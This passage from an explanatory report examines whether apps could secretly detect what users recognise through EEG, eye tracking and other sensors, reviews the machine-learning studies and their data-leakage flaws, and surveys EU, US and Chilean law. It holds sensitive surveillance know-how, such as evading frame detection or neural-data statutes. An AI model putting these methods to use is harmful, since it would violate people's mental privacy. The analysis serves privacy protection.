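Eye tracking needs similar control. Milosavljević and colleagues used a chin rest, repeated the calibration until the average error was below half a degree, and checked every recording. They still left out pupil size because they could not keep the room's lighting and the pictures' brightness constant, and lighting would vary far more in someone's living room.

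Elaad and Zvi used breathing sensors built into the back of the examination chair, because heartbeats often interfered with recordings from the usual chest belt. Earlier work had found that the hidden sensor and the belt recorded similar responses. A prober could therefore measure breathing without the person's knowledge, though the recordings would probably reveal little about someone who isn't hiding anything.

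These losses make a negative result from a covert test nearly useless. Mertens and Allen thought negative results had no useful interpretation even when the examiner could watch the person and enforce the task. In a covert test, the headset might also have slipped, or the person might have been looking at their phone.

### Finding hidden pictures by machine

A picture that a viewer misses still has to appear on the screen, so a computer can record it. Frank and colleagues hid 180 pictures in a Chaplin film, showing each for one frame on a display that refreshed 75 times a second. Software that saved every frame would have captured them all.

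Ordinary screen recording might miss subliminal pictures. At 30 frames a second, it captures only two of every five frames on a 75 Hz display. Frank and colleagues showed a picture every five seconds, which is exactly 375 display frames or 150 recorded ones. If both clocks ran perfectly regularly, the recording would catch either every picture or none, so a detector should record at the display's full rate.

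The detector could then look for frames that differ sharply from both the frame before and the frame after, since a hidden picture changes the image twice in quick succession and a normal film cut changes it only once. Flickering film, explosions in games and fast animations would cause false alarms, though it is unclear how many. A prober might also escape this rule by spreading one picture over several faint frames.

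The content of the saved frames would be a stronger clue than timing. If the frames contain eight bank logos that recur in random order, and the program reads a brain sensor after each one, an investigator has found most of a concealed information test. Checking the content would also work for visible pictures that the user took for decoration.

The recording has to happen somewhere the prober does not control. An operating system could do this for an outside developer's app. If the headset's maker also runs its display software, a user would need an independent device, such as a high-speed camera pointed at the screen.

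### Keeping brain signals from the app

The test also depends on a sensor, and a device can limit what an app receives from it. In 2014, when nobody reviewed brain-computer interface apps for privacy risks, Bonaci and colleagues proposed that a central authority check each app before release. They also proposed a filter called the BCI Anonymizer.

The filter would run on the user's device, in hardware or software, and split the raw brain signal into components. It would give an app only the components the app needed, such as the command to move a cursor. The device would never store or transmit the raw recording. Bonaci and colleagues compare this to a smartphone that gives an app access to some personal data but not the whole address book.

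They had applied for a patent, but their paper reports no test of the filter. They describe separating the signal quickly and accurately in real time as the critical task still to solve. An evaluation would need to show that the filter stops an app from inferring private facts without breaking legitimate apps.

Filtering should be most effective when an app needs a signal unrelated to recognition. A game controlled by imagined hand movements, for example, does not need the P300. But a P300 speller, which lets people type by attending to flashing letters, depends on the same response that a concealed information test measures. If the filter passes on that response, a dishonest developer could replace the letters with bank logos and look for signs of recognition. Bonaci and colleagues include attackers like this, who misuse the app's legitimate processing instead of adding new code, in their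 threat model.

To stop that attack, the device would have to control what appears on the screen as well as what leaves the sensor. It could display the letters itself and tell the app only which one the user chose. The app could not then pair its own pictures with brain responses. But any game that needed to react to the player's brain response to the game's own images would no longer work.

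## What do current AI methods and everyday sensors add?

Machine learning can detect recognition in some cases where the classic scoring misses it, and it can get some information from a single response. It does not yet do this reliably for a new person looking at new items, and some of the highest published scores come from mistakes in how researchers tested their programs. Everyday sensors are further behind. The strong recent results come from laboratories and from people who knew researchers were recording them.

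### From one brain wave to the whole recording

The classic analysis reduces each response to one number, such as the height of the P300 at one electrode, and averages that number over dozens of showings. A learned decoder uses the whole recording, from every electrode and often in many frequency bands. Researchers train it on labelled recordings, adjusting its weights until its output matches the labels. It can then score a new recording, even of a single response.

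In *A Learnable Entropy-Power Scaling Transform with a Radial Basis Function Network*, Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings to distinguish familiar faces from unfamiliar ones. Ten volunteers looked at 100 photographs of famous people they knew and 100 of people they had never seen, for four seconds each, while 59 electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers trained a separate decoder for each volunteer on four blocks of 40 faces and tested it on the fifth. The decoders labelled 73.6% of the faces correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and accuracy for individual volunteers ranged from 62.5% to 92%.

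If the decoder's scores follow normal curves with equal spread, its accuracy is Φ(d/2), so 73.6% corresponds to a d of about 1.26. Under the model for picking one item out of a list, a program that showed eight faces once each would pick the familiar face 47% of the time, compared with 12.5% by guessing. Showing each face four times would double d and raise that to 84%. At the pace of this experiment, those 32 views would take less than five minutes.

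These estimates are probably too optimistic. The familiar faces were photographs of real people and the unfamiliar ones were computer-generated, so the decoder may have learned partly to tell real photographs from artificial ones. When the volunteers recognised a face, they also had to keep recalling what they knew about the person until the face left the screen, which an unaware user would not do. The researchers did not remove the effects of eye movements from the recordings, and they appear to have chosen the decoder's settings by comparing results on the same test blocks.

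The decoder also needed 160 labelled views from the same person, which took about 24 minutes of looking at faces. Someone had to know in advance which of those faces the person recognised.

### Training on other people

A covert prober will rarely have labelled recordings of its user, so it would be easier to train its decoder on volunteers. But brain signals differ considerably between people. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey of deep-learning methods, describes a network that correctly identified which of 40 people a recording came from 62.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. A decoder trained on a group can therefore learn features peculiar to those people instead of the response to a recognised item.

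*EEGFaceSem* (2026), a benchmark for decoding responses to images of faces, reports average AUCs of 0.70 to 0.75 when the training and test recordings came from the same person, and worse results for new people. Combining results across people raised the AUC substantially. This would help a prober only if the same answer applied to all of those people, as when a group has a secret plan.

Some researchers hope to close the gap with foundation models, large networks trained on recordings from many people and then adjusted to a new person with a little of that person's data. The benefit for recognising private facts is still a projection, and larger networks do not necessarily do better on the small datasets that exist. When Yan and colleagues tried several recent deep-learning models on their face data, the best reached 67.7%, while a simpler method with hand-designed features reached about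 72%.

The best evidence that a decoder can work on people it wasn't trained on comes from Kim, Cheon and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Electroencephalogram-Based Deception Detection in Concealed Information Test under Low Stimulus Heterogeneity*. They studied a case that is hard for the classic test, where every participant has already encountered all the items. Sixty people reached into five boxes and identified by touch the rings, bracelets, necklaces, earrings and watches inside. Half also stole something from one box. Everyone then read sentences such as "Did you steal a ring?", shown in parts on a screen. They pressed one key if the item was a banknote, the target, and another key for anything else.

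The usual method of comparing P300s in random samples of trials detected 15 of the 30 thieves. EEGNet, a small neural network designed for EEG, detected 23. Each wrongly flagged one of the 30 innocent people. The researchers tested the network only on people whose recordings they had not used to train it. The stolen item differed from thief to thief, so the network could not succeed just by learning the response to one word. Simpler machine-learning methods classified between 67% and 75% of people correctly, compared with 73% for the usual method.

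Detecting eight more thieves is a real improvement, but the network did so by comparing averages of 44 responses per person to each kind of item, not by reading single responses. The researchers also multiplied the training data by blending in a few trials from other volunteers. Without this step, the network still detected 23 thieves but wrongly flagged four innocent people. Even the one false alarm in 30 with this step is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 15%.

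The thieves in the experiment also had a reason to care about the result, because they believed that failing the test would cut their payment by 40%. The network also needed information about which item was the probe. A prober without that information could try each of the five valuables in turn, but at a false-alarm rate of one in 30 per try, about 16% of naive people would fail at least one try.

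### How a score of 0.985 became 0.604

Kim and colleagues knew of only two earlier attempts to use deep learning in an EEG-based concealed information test. One of them trained and tested its program on recordings from the same participants. This is called data leakage, where information about the test cases gets into the training data, so the score overstates how well the program would do on new cases.

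In *Automating Learner Assessment*, Nanayakkara and Halloluwa (2026) tested whether EEG could reveal which material a student already knew, as a way to measure learning. Twenty-three volunteers looked at familiar and unfamiliar faces and equations for 2.5 seconds each and silently counted the familiar ones. A 14-electrode cap recorded their brain activity 256 times a second.

The researchers cut the recordings into half-second slices, each overlapping the next by seven-eighths. They measured the strength of six frequency bands at each electrode in every slice, and trained more than a dozen programs to sort the slices into four classes: familiar faces, unfamiliar faces, familiar equations and unfamiliar equations.

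In one analysis, the researchers shuffled all 3,960 slices, split them into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The best program had an F1 score of 0.985, while guessing would score about 0.25. F1 combines the share of a class's members that a program finds with how often it is right when it names that class. In the other analysis, they kept all the slices from one block of recording together, so that none of a test slice's neighbours were in the training data. The same program scored 0.604.

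With a random split, each neighbour of a test slice has an 80% chance of being in the training data, so the chance that at least one of the two closest neighbours is there is 96% (1 − 0.2²). A program can therefore label most test slices by matching them to near-copies, without learning anything about familiarity. One of the programs, k-nearest neighbours, works almost entirely this way, giving each slice the most common label among the 15 most similar training slices. Its score fell from 0.915 to 0.484.

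Even the 0.604 score needs careful interpretation, because the four classes combine two tasks, telling faces from equations and telling familiar items from unfamiliar ones. Faces and equations look very different, and a program that told them apart perfectly but guessed about familiarity would score 0.50. In a separate analysis, a program distinguished faces from equations about 95% of the time. If it did equally well in the four-way task, its decisions about familiarity would have been right about 64% of the time (0.604/0.95). This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different kinds of test.

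The paper's own tests of familiarity gave better results. Nanayakkara and Halloluwa left out each block in turn, trained the program on the rest, and measured the share of slices in the left-out block that it labelled correctly. The average was 0.899 for faces and 0.759 for equations. When they shuffled the labels among the blocks 1,000 times, the averages were 0.524 and 0.543, and few shuffles did as well as the real labels (p = 0.002 and 0.012). The recordings therefore probably contained some information about familiarity.

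How much is unclear, for several reasons:

- The face result rests on 13 blocks and the equation result on 24.
- The researchers did not keep track of which participant each block came from. There were 37 blocks and 23 people, so if each block came from one person, some people supplied more than one. Leaving out one block would then leave the same person's other blocks in the training data.
- Each block contained only one class, although the paper describes showing familiar and unfamiliar images in random order. If images of one kind did appear together, slow changes in the recording could have stood in for familiarity.
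- At one slice every sixteenth of a second, 3,960 slices amount to less than five minutes of signal. The images were on the screen for about two and a half hours in total.

The fast frequency bands, above 13 cycles a second, contributed most. Tension in the face and jaw muscles produces electrical activity in the same range, and some of the most informative electrodes sit near those muscles. The participants were also counting the familiar items, so the programs may have detected the counting.

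### Shortcuts that survive a careful split

Some shortcuts come from using the same items in training and testing. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) describes this problem in a public dataset in which ten people saw 72 pictures, 72 times each. Researchers have used the recordings to train programs to identify which of six categories of picture a person is looking at. Of the 19 papers that used the dataset, 18 appear to have tested their programs on new responses to the same pictures. A program could therefore get the category right by learning the response to each individual picture.

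Kilgallen and colleagues trained programs from these papers and tested each on both old and new pictures. They estimated that the published method had overstated accuracy by about 4.5% to 7.4%. When they put the pictures into made-up categories whose members had nothing in common, the programs could "decode" those too, so the researchers warn that the same method could be used to support claims of extrasensory perception.

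The effect can be much larger. Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, examined programs that infer people's emotions from EEG recorded while they watch videos. Researchers had assigned one emotion to each video, so a program could get the right answer by recognising the video. Testing on new people did not remove this shortcut. When the videos were new as well, the programs' scores fell by between 2 and 44 percentage points.

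By contrast, sharing material between training and testing does little harm in some tasks. *CoupleFlow* (2026) deals with programs that use EEG to identify which of several speakers a person is listening to. Using the same stories in training and testing raised accuracy by at most two points, while using slices of the same trial in both raised it by 16.7 to 31.5 points.

In the second analysis of the Chaplin-film experiment, a classifier trained on Obama's portrait picked out the same portrait later in the film. A program that has learned only one picture is of little use to a covert prober. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends splitting training and test data by session, block or person, because recordings made close together share slow drifts, changes in electrode contact and the person's general state. A prober needs a program that works on a new person, with new items, on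 another day, so a convincing test would change all three at once.

### Would decoding words remove the need for a list?

A program that turned brain activity directly into text would not need probes or a list of candidate answers. Decoding imagined speech from scalp recordings comes closest to this without surgery, but a prober could not yet use it.

*Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) tested decoders on people whose recordings had not been used to train them, using three public datasets. In one, people had imagined saying either whole words or single speech sounds. A program could tell with 84% accuracy whether the prompt had been a word or a sound, so it could do well on other tasks without decoding any speech. When the analysis included only the seven speech sounds, the decoder's apparent advantage over guessing fell from 2.9 percentage points to slightly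 below zero.

In these experiments, people imagine a particular word or sound when prompted, which gives researchers both a signal and a correct label. People don't constantly recite a PIN in their heads, so even a better imagined-speech decoder could pick it up only if the person happened to rehearse it while wearing the sensor. The people running a covert program would not know when that was.

Recognition tests require less of a person, who has to wear the sensor and attend to the item but doesn't have to call anything to mind. The attack on typed PINs that Xia and colleagues describe only requires the person to type normally while wearing the sensor.

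### Programs that read gaze

Eye tracking needs no contact with the body, and machine learning can combine many weak measures of where and how long a person looks. *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 people, 20 of whom had copied exam questions from a lecturer's computer. The test had seven questions, such as what the thief used to open the door. After each question, four pictures appeared together for 7.5 seconds, and the whole set ran three times.

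The researchers trained programs on all but two participants, then used them to classify those two from 19 measures of gaze and pupil size. The best program classified 37 of the 39 participants correctly. A professional polygraph examination of the same people classified 30 of 34 correctly, with five recordings excluded. The eye test took 10 minutes and the polygraph took 30.

The score of 37 is probably too high. The two other types of program classified 74% and 64% of people correctly, and the researchers chose the settings that worked best for each program on the same 39 people. The two groups also overlapped a lot. Thieves looked at the critical picture for a median of 0.8 seconds in total, compared with 0.5 seconds for innocent people.

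Milosavljević and colleagues, who also showed four pictures at a time, could hardly distinguish innocent people from thieves who hid their knowledge. The two results may differ because of the choice of program or how hard the thieves tried to hide what they knew. The difference matters less for covert probing, where nobody is trying to hide anything. However, both experiments gave people a question or an unfinished sentence before each display.

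A program trained on one display may misread eye movements on another. Foucher and Huckauf (2026), in *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements*, asked 30 people to choose one of six numbered cards and then showed them the cards in pairs. People made about one more fixation per display when they were trying to conceal their card than when they were trying to reveal it, and their fixations were almost 0.3 seconds shorter. The effect reverses when items appear one at a time, and a user who is neither concealing nor revealing anything may show neither pattern.

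### What everyday sensors record

Besides the Emotiv and NeuroSky headsets, Xia and colleagues list consumer EEG devices from InteraXon and OpenBCI. They cite a 2016 analysis of app stores for such devices, which found that most apps had unrestricted access to the user's brain signals.

These devices usually sample fast enough. A device that takes 256 samples a second can capture activity of up to 128 cycles a second, far faster than the P300. Yan and colleagues recorded at 1,000 samples a second but reduced the data to 250. Chen and colleagues recorded pupils 1,000 times a second but analysed only 100 samples a second. Milosavljević and colleagues used a portable eye tracker that took 60 samples a second, and found that total viewing time and the number of looks and fixations carried most of the information. A webcam that takes 30 pictures a second could in principle measure these.

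Microsaccades, however, are tiny eye movements that last only a few hundredths of a second, and a webcam recording 30 frames per second takes a picture only every 33 milliseconds. Rosenzweig and Bonneh's results with masked faces are therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary camera could do.

Noise is the larger problem. Kim and colleagues kept the electrical resistance between the electrodes and the scalp low and discarded stretches of the recording with large disturbances. Among the thieves in their experiment, the average P300 was 8.2 microvolts for the stolen item and 5.8 for the others, a difference of 2.4. A headset with twice the noise would need four times as many showings, or 240 of each item instead of 60.

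A headband touches the forehead and earbuds sit in the ears, both far from where the P300 is strongest, so they would record a weaker P300. More advanced software can make better use of a weak signal, but it can't restore information that the sensor didn't record.

The table sets everyday devices beside the closest laboratory evidence. The last column lists what a covert version would still have to overcome.

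| Everyday device | Closest laboratory evidence | Remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| EEG headband or earbuds | Kim and colleagues: 23 of 30 thieves, with 30 electrodes | Few electrodes, far from where the P300 is strongest; more movement |
| Webcam or headset that tracks gaze | Milosavljević and colleagues: 92% accuracy for people hiding nothing, at 60 samples a second | Chin rest, careful calibration and a question on the screen |
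| Camera that measures pupil size | Chen and colleagues: 55% and 33% of people detected | Constant light and pictures of equal brightness |
| Watch or webcam that measures pulse | klein Selle and colleagues: AUC of 0.49 for heart rate when people hid nothing | The signal seems to depend on hiding |
| Wristband that measures skin conductance | klein Selle and colleagues: AUC of 0.84 when people hid nothing | Weaker signal at the wrist than at the fingers; long gaps between items |

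Smartwatches measure the pulse by shining light into the skin. A webcam can estimate it from slight changes in the colour of the face, a method called remote photoplethysmography. Celniak and colleagues list this method among the contactless alternatives to the polygraph. Either device could record a user for hours without attracting attention.

Skin conductance is more promising than the pulse because it depends less on whether the person is trying to hide what they recognise. However, the wrist has fewer sweat glands than the fingers, and exercise, heat and typing would change skin conductance regardless of the item on the screen.

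None of the recognition experiments in the table used earbuds, a watch, a webcam or a mixed-reality headset. The claim that such devices could detect recognition in unsuspecting users is an extrapolation from experiments with better equipment and more cooperative people.

### A test that needs only a keyboard

Reaction-time tests, which need no sensor, are among the most accurate versions of the test when people follow the instructions. In *Speed versus accuracy instructions in the response time concealed information test*, Lubczyk, Lukács and Ansorge (2022) tested 235 students in a laboratory, using each student's own surname and birthday as the probes. The students took about 77 milliseconds longer to respond to the probes than to the irrelevant items. The AUC, calculated against simulated naive people, was between 0.957 and 0.969, depending on the instructions.

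The instructions made little difference. The researchers had told some students to be fast, others to be accurate and the rest neither, and the slowing was almost the same in all three groups. But the test required a lot from everyone. Besides the usual task of pressing one key for the target and another for everything else, each student had to:

- sort extra words such as "mine", "familiar" and "other" with the same two keys, which makes it harder to press "unfamiliar" for a familiar name
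- respond within one second, or see a message in red that they were too slow
- pass three practice rounds, repeating any round in which they made too many mistakes
- respond to each name and date 18 times, in 324 trials altogether.

The main test takes six to seven minutes, at about 1.2 seconds per trial. All 240 students who began the experiment finished it. Other researchers, working online, had suggested that the extra words make people more likely to quit. Students in a laboratory for course credit have more reason to stay than someone using a free app.

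The one-second limit is there partly to prevent cheating, since people with unlimited time can slow down their responses to the irrelevant items. An unaware user has no reason to cheat, but without the limit people also pause, read a message or look away, and these delays can be many times longer than the 77 milliseconds the test is meant to measure.

An online version of the test worked in a 2023 experiment by klein Selle and colleagues, though its AUC of 0.74 was well below that of the laboratory test. The task, sorting words into cities and names, would pass for a simple game.

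## Which laws would apply to covert probing?

Suppose a company releases a free game for a headset that records brain signals. While people play, the game flashes photographs for a single frame each, some of strangers and some of people the player might know. A program compares the responses and sends the company a list of the faces each player seems to recognise. No published experiment shows that this would work reliably, but most of the laws below would apply even if it didn't.

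In the EU, data protection law would probably forbid the game, but the AI Act's ban on subliminal techniques may not cover it. In the United States, which laws apply depends on the state and the type of sensor.

### The EU's ban on subliminal techniques

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, break the ban in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which have to hold:

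- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must impair people's ability to make an informed decision enough that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

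A game that uses a trained decoder would meet the first condition. According to Elizalde Carranza's *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, the Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so a game that used a fixed formula to compare average responses might fall outside it.

The game may not meet the second condition, although the guidelines list images flashed during a video too quickly to register as an example of a subliminal technique. They describe such techniques as capable of influencing behaviour, and the photographs serve only to provoke a response that the game can measure. The company might also argue that players can see the photographs, since most students in the Chaplin-film experiment had noticed something.

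### Does a probe that only reads distort behaviour?

The case against applying the ban rests on the third condition. A brain's response to a face is not a decision, and the player keeps playing as before. Elizalde Carranza argues that the ban can apply to devices that stimulate the brain, because these can alter behaviour, but not to devices that only record and represent its signals. The guidelines also call for a narrow reading of all the bans in Article 5, because those bans carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

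The best evidence on the other side is the guidelines' example of a game that people control partly through headgear that detects brain activity. AI may "train the user's brain surreptitiously" to reveal sensitive information, such as personal bank information, or infer it from the neural data, in a way that can cause significant harm. The Commission presents this as a case of the subliminal manipulation that the ban targets, and it closely resembles the game with the hidden photographs.

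However, the example never explains what the player does differently as a result. Elizalde Carranza writes that it adds confusion, because it illustrates reading from the brain when the ban requires a change in behaviour. *Neurotechnologies Under The AI Act*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, concludes that the ban is unlikely to apply to the Commission's example. The firm assumes that the example refers to research on decoding passwords as people type them, which involves no hidden stimuli. The 2012 experiment with gaming headsets, which tried to identify students' banks by showing them pictures, is a closer match. But it doesn't solve the problem with the example, because the researchers trained a program to read the students' brains and did not try to change what the students did.

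A better argument for applying the ban is that, by concealing the test, the company stops players from making an informed decision about whether to play. Many would have refused to install the game or give it access to the headset if they had known about the photographs. The guidelines support this argument by making clear that the company need not intend to distort anyone's behaviour. They also suggest borrowing from EU consumer law, under which a practice only has to be likely to affect an average consumer's decision. In its 2013 *Trento Sviluppo* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that even the decision to enter a shop can count as a consumer decision.

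This argument works better for a deceptive technique than for a subliminal one, because describing the app as an ordinary game might persuade people to keep playing, while the flashes don't. But the guidelines define deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information, and the company may only have kept quiet.

The player's decision must also cause significant harm. A list of familiar faces could cause such harm if it exposed a journalist's source or helped an abusive man find out whom his former partner knows. If the company only used the list to choose advertisements, a regulator would struggle to show significant harm.

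The ban would apply much more clearly if the company used the list to manipulate people, for instance by generating a video of a player's friend recommending a fraudulent investment. The guidelines give a chatbot that impersonates a friend or relative as an example of a deceptive technique. But the violation would then be the fraud, and the probe would only have helped prepare it.

Chaudhuri (2025), in *Playing with the Brain*, supports a broad view of the ban. Chaudhuri notes that a user's consent does not lift it, except for medical treatment, and links it to the European Convention on Human Rights, which permits limits on how people express their beliefs but mentions none on thought itself. Secretly compiling a list of the people someone recognises seems to intrude on thought. But Chaudhuri's argument concerns systems that alter how people think, so it doesn't settle whether the ban also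 covers systems that only read thoughts.

A probe that only reads probably falls outside the ban as the Act is worded. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading. It warns that brain interfaces give more control over which stimuli people see, but the warning applies only "insofar as they may materially distort their behaviour" in a significantly harmful way (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Commission's example could still influence national regulators. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

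The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 5(1)(a). The amendment adds bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

### Other EU bans that might apply

Another part of Article 5 bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, whether or not anyone's behaviour changes. The game could break this rule if it showed faces from gay dating profiles and labelled players as gay when they recognised enough of them. A plain list of familiar faces would not break it, because it puts nobody in a category. Recognising a politician, for instance, reveals very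 little about how someone votes.

The Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and treats it as high-risk elsewhere. Bird & Bird suggest that a P300 test in court could count as emotion recognition, because the guidelines list attention and lying among the emotions and intentions such systems infer. But recognising a face is neither an emotion nor an intention, and lawmakers dropped an earlier draft's references to "thoughts" and "states of mind". If a regulator did classify the game as emotion recognition, the Act would require the company to tell players, so the test could not stay covert.

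EU broadcasting law separately bans subliminal techniques, but only in commercial communications, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* explains. A hidden bank logo that promotes the bank would break this ban. A logo shown only to find out who banks there probably would not, because it isn't advertising anything.

### EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. It therefore applies to the brain recording, eye movements, skin conductance and the list of faces, even if the list is inaccurate. The people in the photographs have rights too, since a photograph of an identifiable private person is also personal data.

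Under the GDPR, the company would need a legal basis for collecting the data and would have to tell players what it was collecting and why. Consent to "brain control" of a game would not cover a test of whom the player knows, because consent has to be specific and informed. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the GDPR's fairness principle also rules out processing that is unexpected or misleading for the person concerned. A covert probe is useful because it is secret, and that secrecy makes it hard to justify under the GDPR. Fines for breaking these principles can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

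It is less clear whether the stricter rules for sensitive data in Article 9 apply. Brain recordings can identify people, but Article 9 covers biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone, and the game's company already knows who its players are.

Data from covert probing is more likely to count as health data. The GDPR's preamble lists information about a person's "physiological or biomedical state" as health data, whatever its source, and a broad reading would cover brain signals, heart rate and skin conductance. On a narrow reading, a recording counts only if it reveals something about the person's health. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drafted guidelines on neural data, but the draft leaves open which neural data should count as sensitive.

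Data can also be sensitive because of what can be inferred from it. In 2022, the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required some officials to publish their partners' names online. It held that Article 9 applies because a partner's name can indirectly reveal sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a list showing that a player recognises an oncologist, an imam and the staff of an abortion clinic could be sensitive, although each photograph alone reveals little.

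In the EU, the GDPR does not apply to purely personal activities, and the AI Act exempts people who use AI systems for personal, non-professional purposes. A jealous husband who tested his wife's reactions to photographs of her colleagues might therefore fall outside both laws, although the company that sold him the program would still have to comply with them. Other laws, such as those on harassment, might apply to him.

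### US state laws on neural data

Five US states protect neural data by statute. They are California, Colorado, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont, which passed its law in 2026 (Cooley, *From Maple to Mind Taps*, 2026). Most of them define neural data and add it to the sensitive information that a general consumer privacy law already protects, as Collins told Vermont's legislature in *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026). Montana added it to a genetic privacy law. Delaware's legislature has also passed a bill, which the governor had not yet signed when Pluribus News published *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*.

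The definitions differ in ways that matter a great deal for a covert probe.

Colorado passed the first US neural-data law in 2024. It covers measurements of both the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) and the peripheral nervous system (the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body). But it classes neural data as a kind of "biological data", which includes only data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify people. The company behind the game is trying to find out whom its players know, rather than to identify them, so the law may not treat its recordings as sensitive. The list of faces could still be sensitive if the company used it to infer a player's religion or sexual orientation, for example.

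California's law, also from 2024, has no such limit. It covers information generated by measuring the central or peripheral nervous system, unless it was inferred from non-neural information. The game's recordings clearly qualify, and the list probably does too, since the company derives it from them. California does not require consent in advance, but the company has to tell players what it collects, and players can then order it to limit its use of sensitive information. A player who doesn't know about the test can't give that order, so the company's first breach would be failing to disclose what it collects. The law also applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as handling the data of 100,000 consumers or households, so it might not cover a small developer.

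Connecticut requires consent for sensitive data, but the only neural data it covers comes from the central nervous system. This includes EEG but not skin conductance, because the nerves that control the sweat glands belong to the peripheral nervous system.

Montana's law covers both systems but excludes what it calls the downstream physical effects of neural activity, such as pupil dilation, motor activity and breathing rate. Eye movements are excluded because they are motor activity. Skin conductance is probably excluded too, because sweating is also a physical effect of nerve activity, though it is not one of the listed examples.

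Eye movements are hard to fit into any of these definitions, including California's. A camera records the position of the eyeball, which results from nerve activity, so a company could argue that it never measured the nerve activity itself. Skin conductance is a closer case in California because the sweat glands respond directly to peripheral nerves, but an electrode on the finger still measures sweat. A company that wanted to avoid the neural-data rules could therefore switch from EEG to eye tracking and learn some of the same facts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* discusses how lawmakers can define neural data when the term could in theory cover anything that reveals mental activity.

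This problem arises partly from lawmakers' focus on data. In Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025), Sean Pauzauskie, medical director of the Neurorights Foundation, says the laws in Colorado, California and Montana are meant to protect the data, not to regulate algorithms that might use it. A law against secretly inferring what people recognise would not need to name a sensor. According to Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States*, some newer bills count information derived from behaviour as neural data and others exclude it.

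Enforcement falls mainly to state officials. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) found that most of the 2026 bills rely on state attorneys general, though bills in Illinois and one in Vermont (not the one that became law) would let individuals sue. A right to sue does little for people who never learn that a company tested them, so official investigations matter more for covert probing than for an ordinary data breach.

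### US federal law

No federal statute specifically regulates neural data, and Congress had passed none of the bills on the subject as of Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026). Three Democratic senators introduced the best-known bill, the MIND Act, in 2025. It would first order the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study the issue. Unlike most of the state laws, it also covers related data, such as eye movements and heart rate, when they can reveal mental states.

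The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to recordings made in medical care, so it would not cover a game. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a game that secretly tests its players is a plausible example. Revision Legal regards this as narrower protection than the state laws give, which is true of neural data in general. But the FTC's power doesn't depend on the sensor, so for a covert test that uses eye tracking, it may well give broader protection than a neural-data statute.

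### Chile's constitution and the Emotiv ruling

In 2021, Chile became the first country to mention brain activity in its constitution. The amendment requires scientific and technological development to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires lawmakers to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. This wording covers the signal and, on a natural reading, what a company infers from it. It does not mention eye movements or skin conductance, though a court could protect them under the broader requirement to respect mental integrity.

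Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023, in a case against Emotiv, the company whose gaming headset Martinovic and colleagues had used. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, bought an Emotiv headset and used it with a free licence. The company stored his brain recordings on its servers, and he could not export them without paying. Emotiv argued that he had accepted its terms. The court ordered the company to delete his data and told Chile's health and customs authorities to examine the product. It also held that companies need a person's express consent before using such data for scientific research, even if the data has been anonymised.

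Girardi knew that the headset was recording him. The players in the hypothetical game would also know they were being recorded, but they would not know what the company was testing, so they would have a stronger claim on consent. The ruling shows that a person can use the Chilean constitution directly against a private company. However, Chilean judgments formally bind only the parties to the case, and the court did not have to decide whether a company may draw inferences from recordings that a person has properly agreed to.

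Elizalde Carranza doubts that people need new rights of this kind, arguing that the AI Act already mitigates many of the risks of neurotechnology. Covert probing is a difficult case for that argument because, as Elizalde Carranza reads the Act, its ban on subliminal techniques does not cover a device that only records. EU residents would depend mostly on the GDPR, which has no special category for brain data but covers personal data from any sensor.

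### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for informed consent and transparency, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers. Its protections cover neural data and other data that allow inferences about mental states, such as eye tracking. By the same reasoning, they would cover skin conductance. The recommendation creates no legal duties for companies, and governments have to pass laws to give it effect.

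The table compares the rules and, for the US states, shows whether the special rules for neural or sensitive data apply. Where they don't, a state's ordinary privacy law may still give weaker protection.

| Rules | Brain recording | List of recognised faces | Eye movements | Skin conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado | Only if used to identify people | Only if it reveals a sensitive trait | Only if used to identify people | Only if used to identify people |
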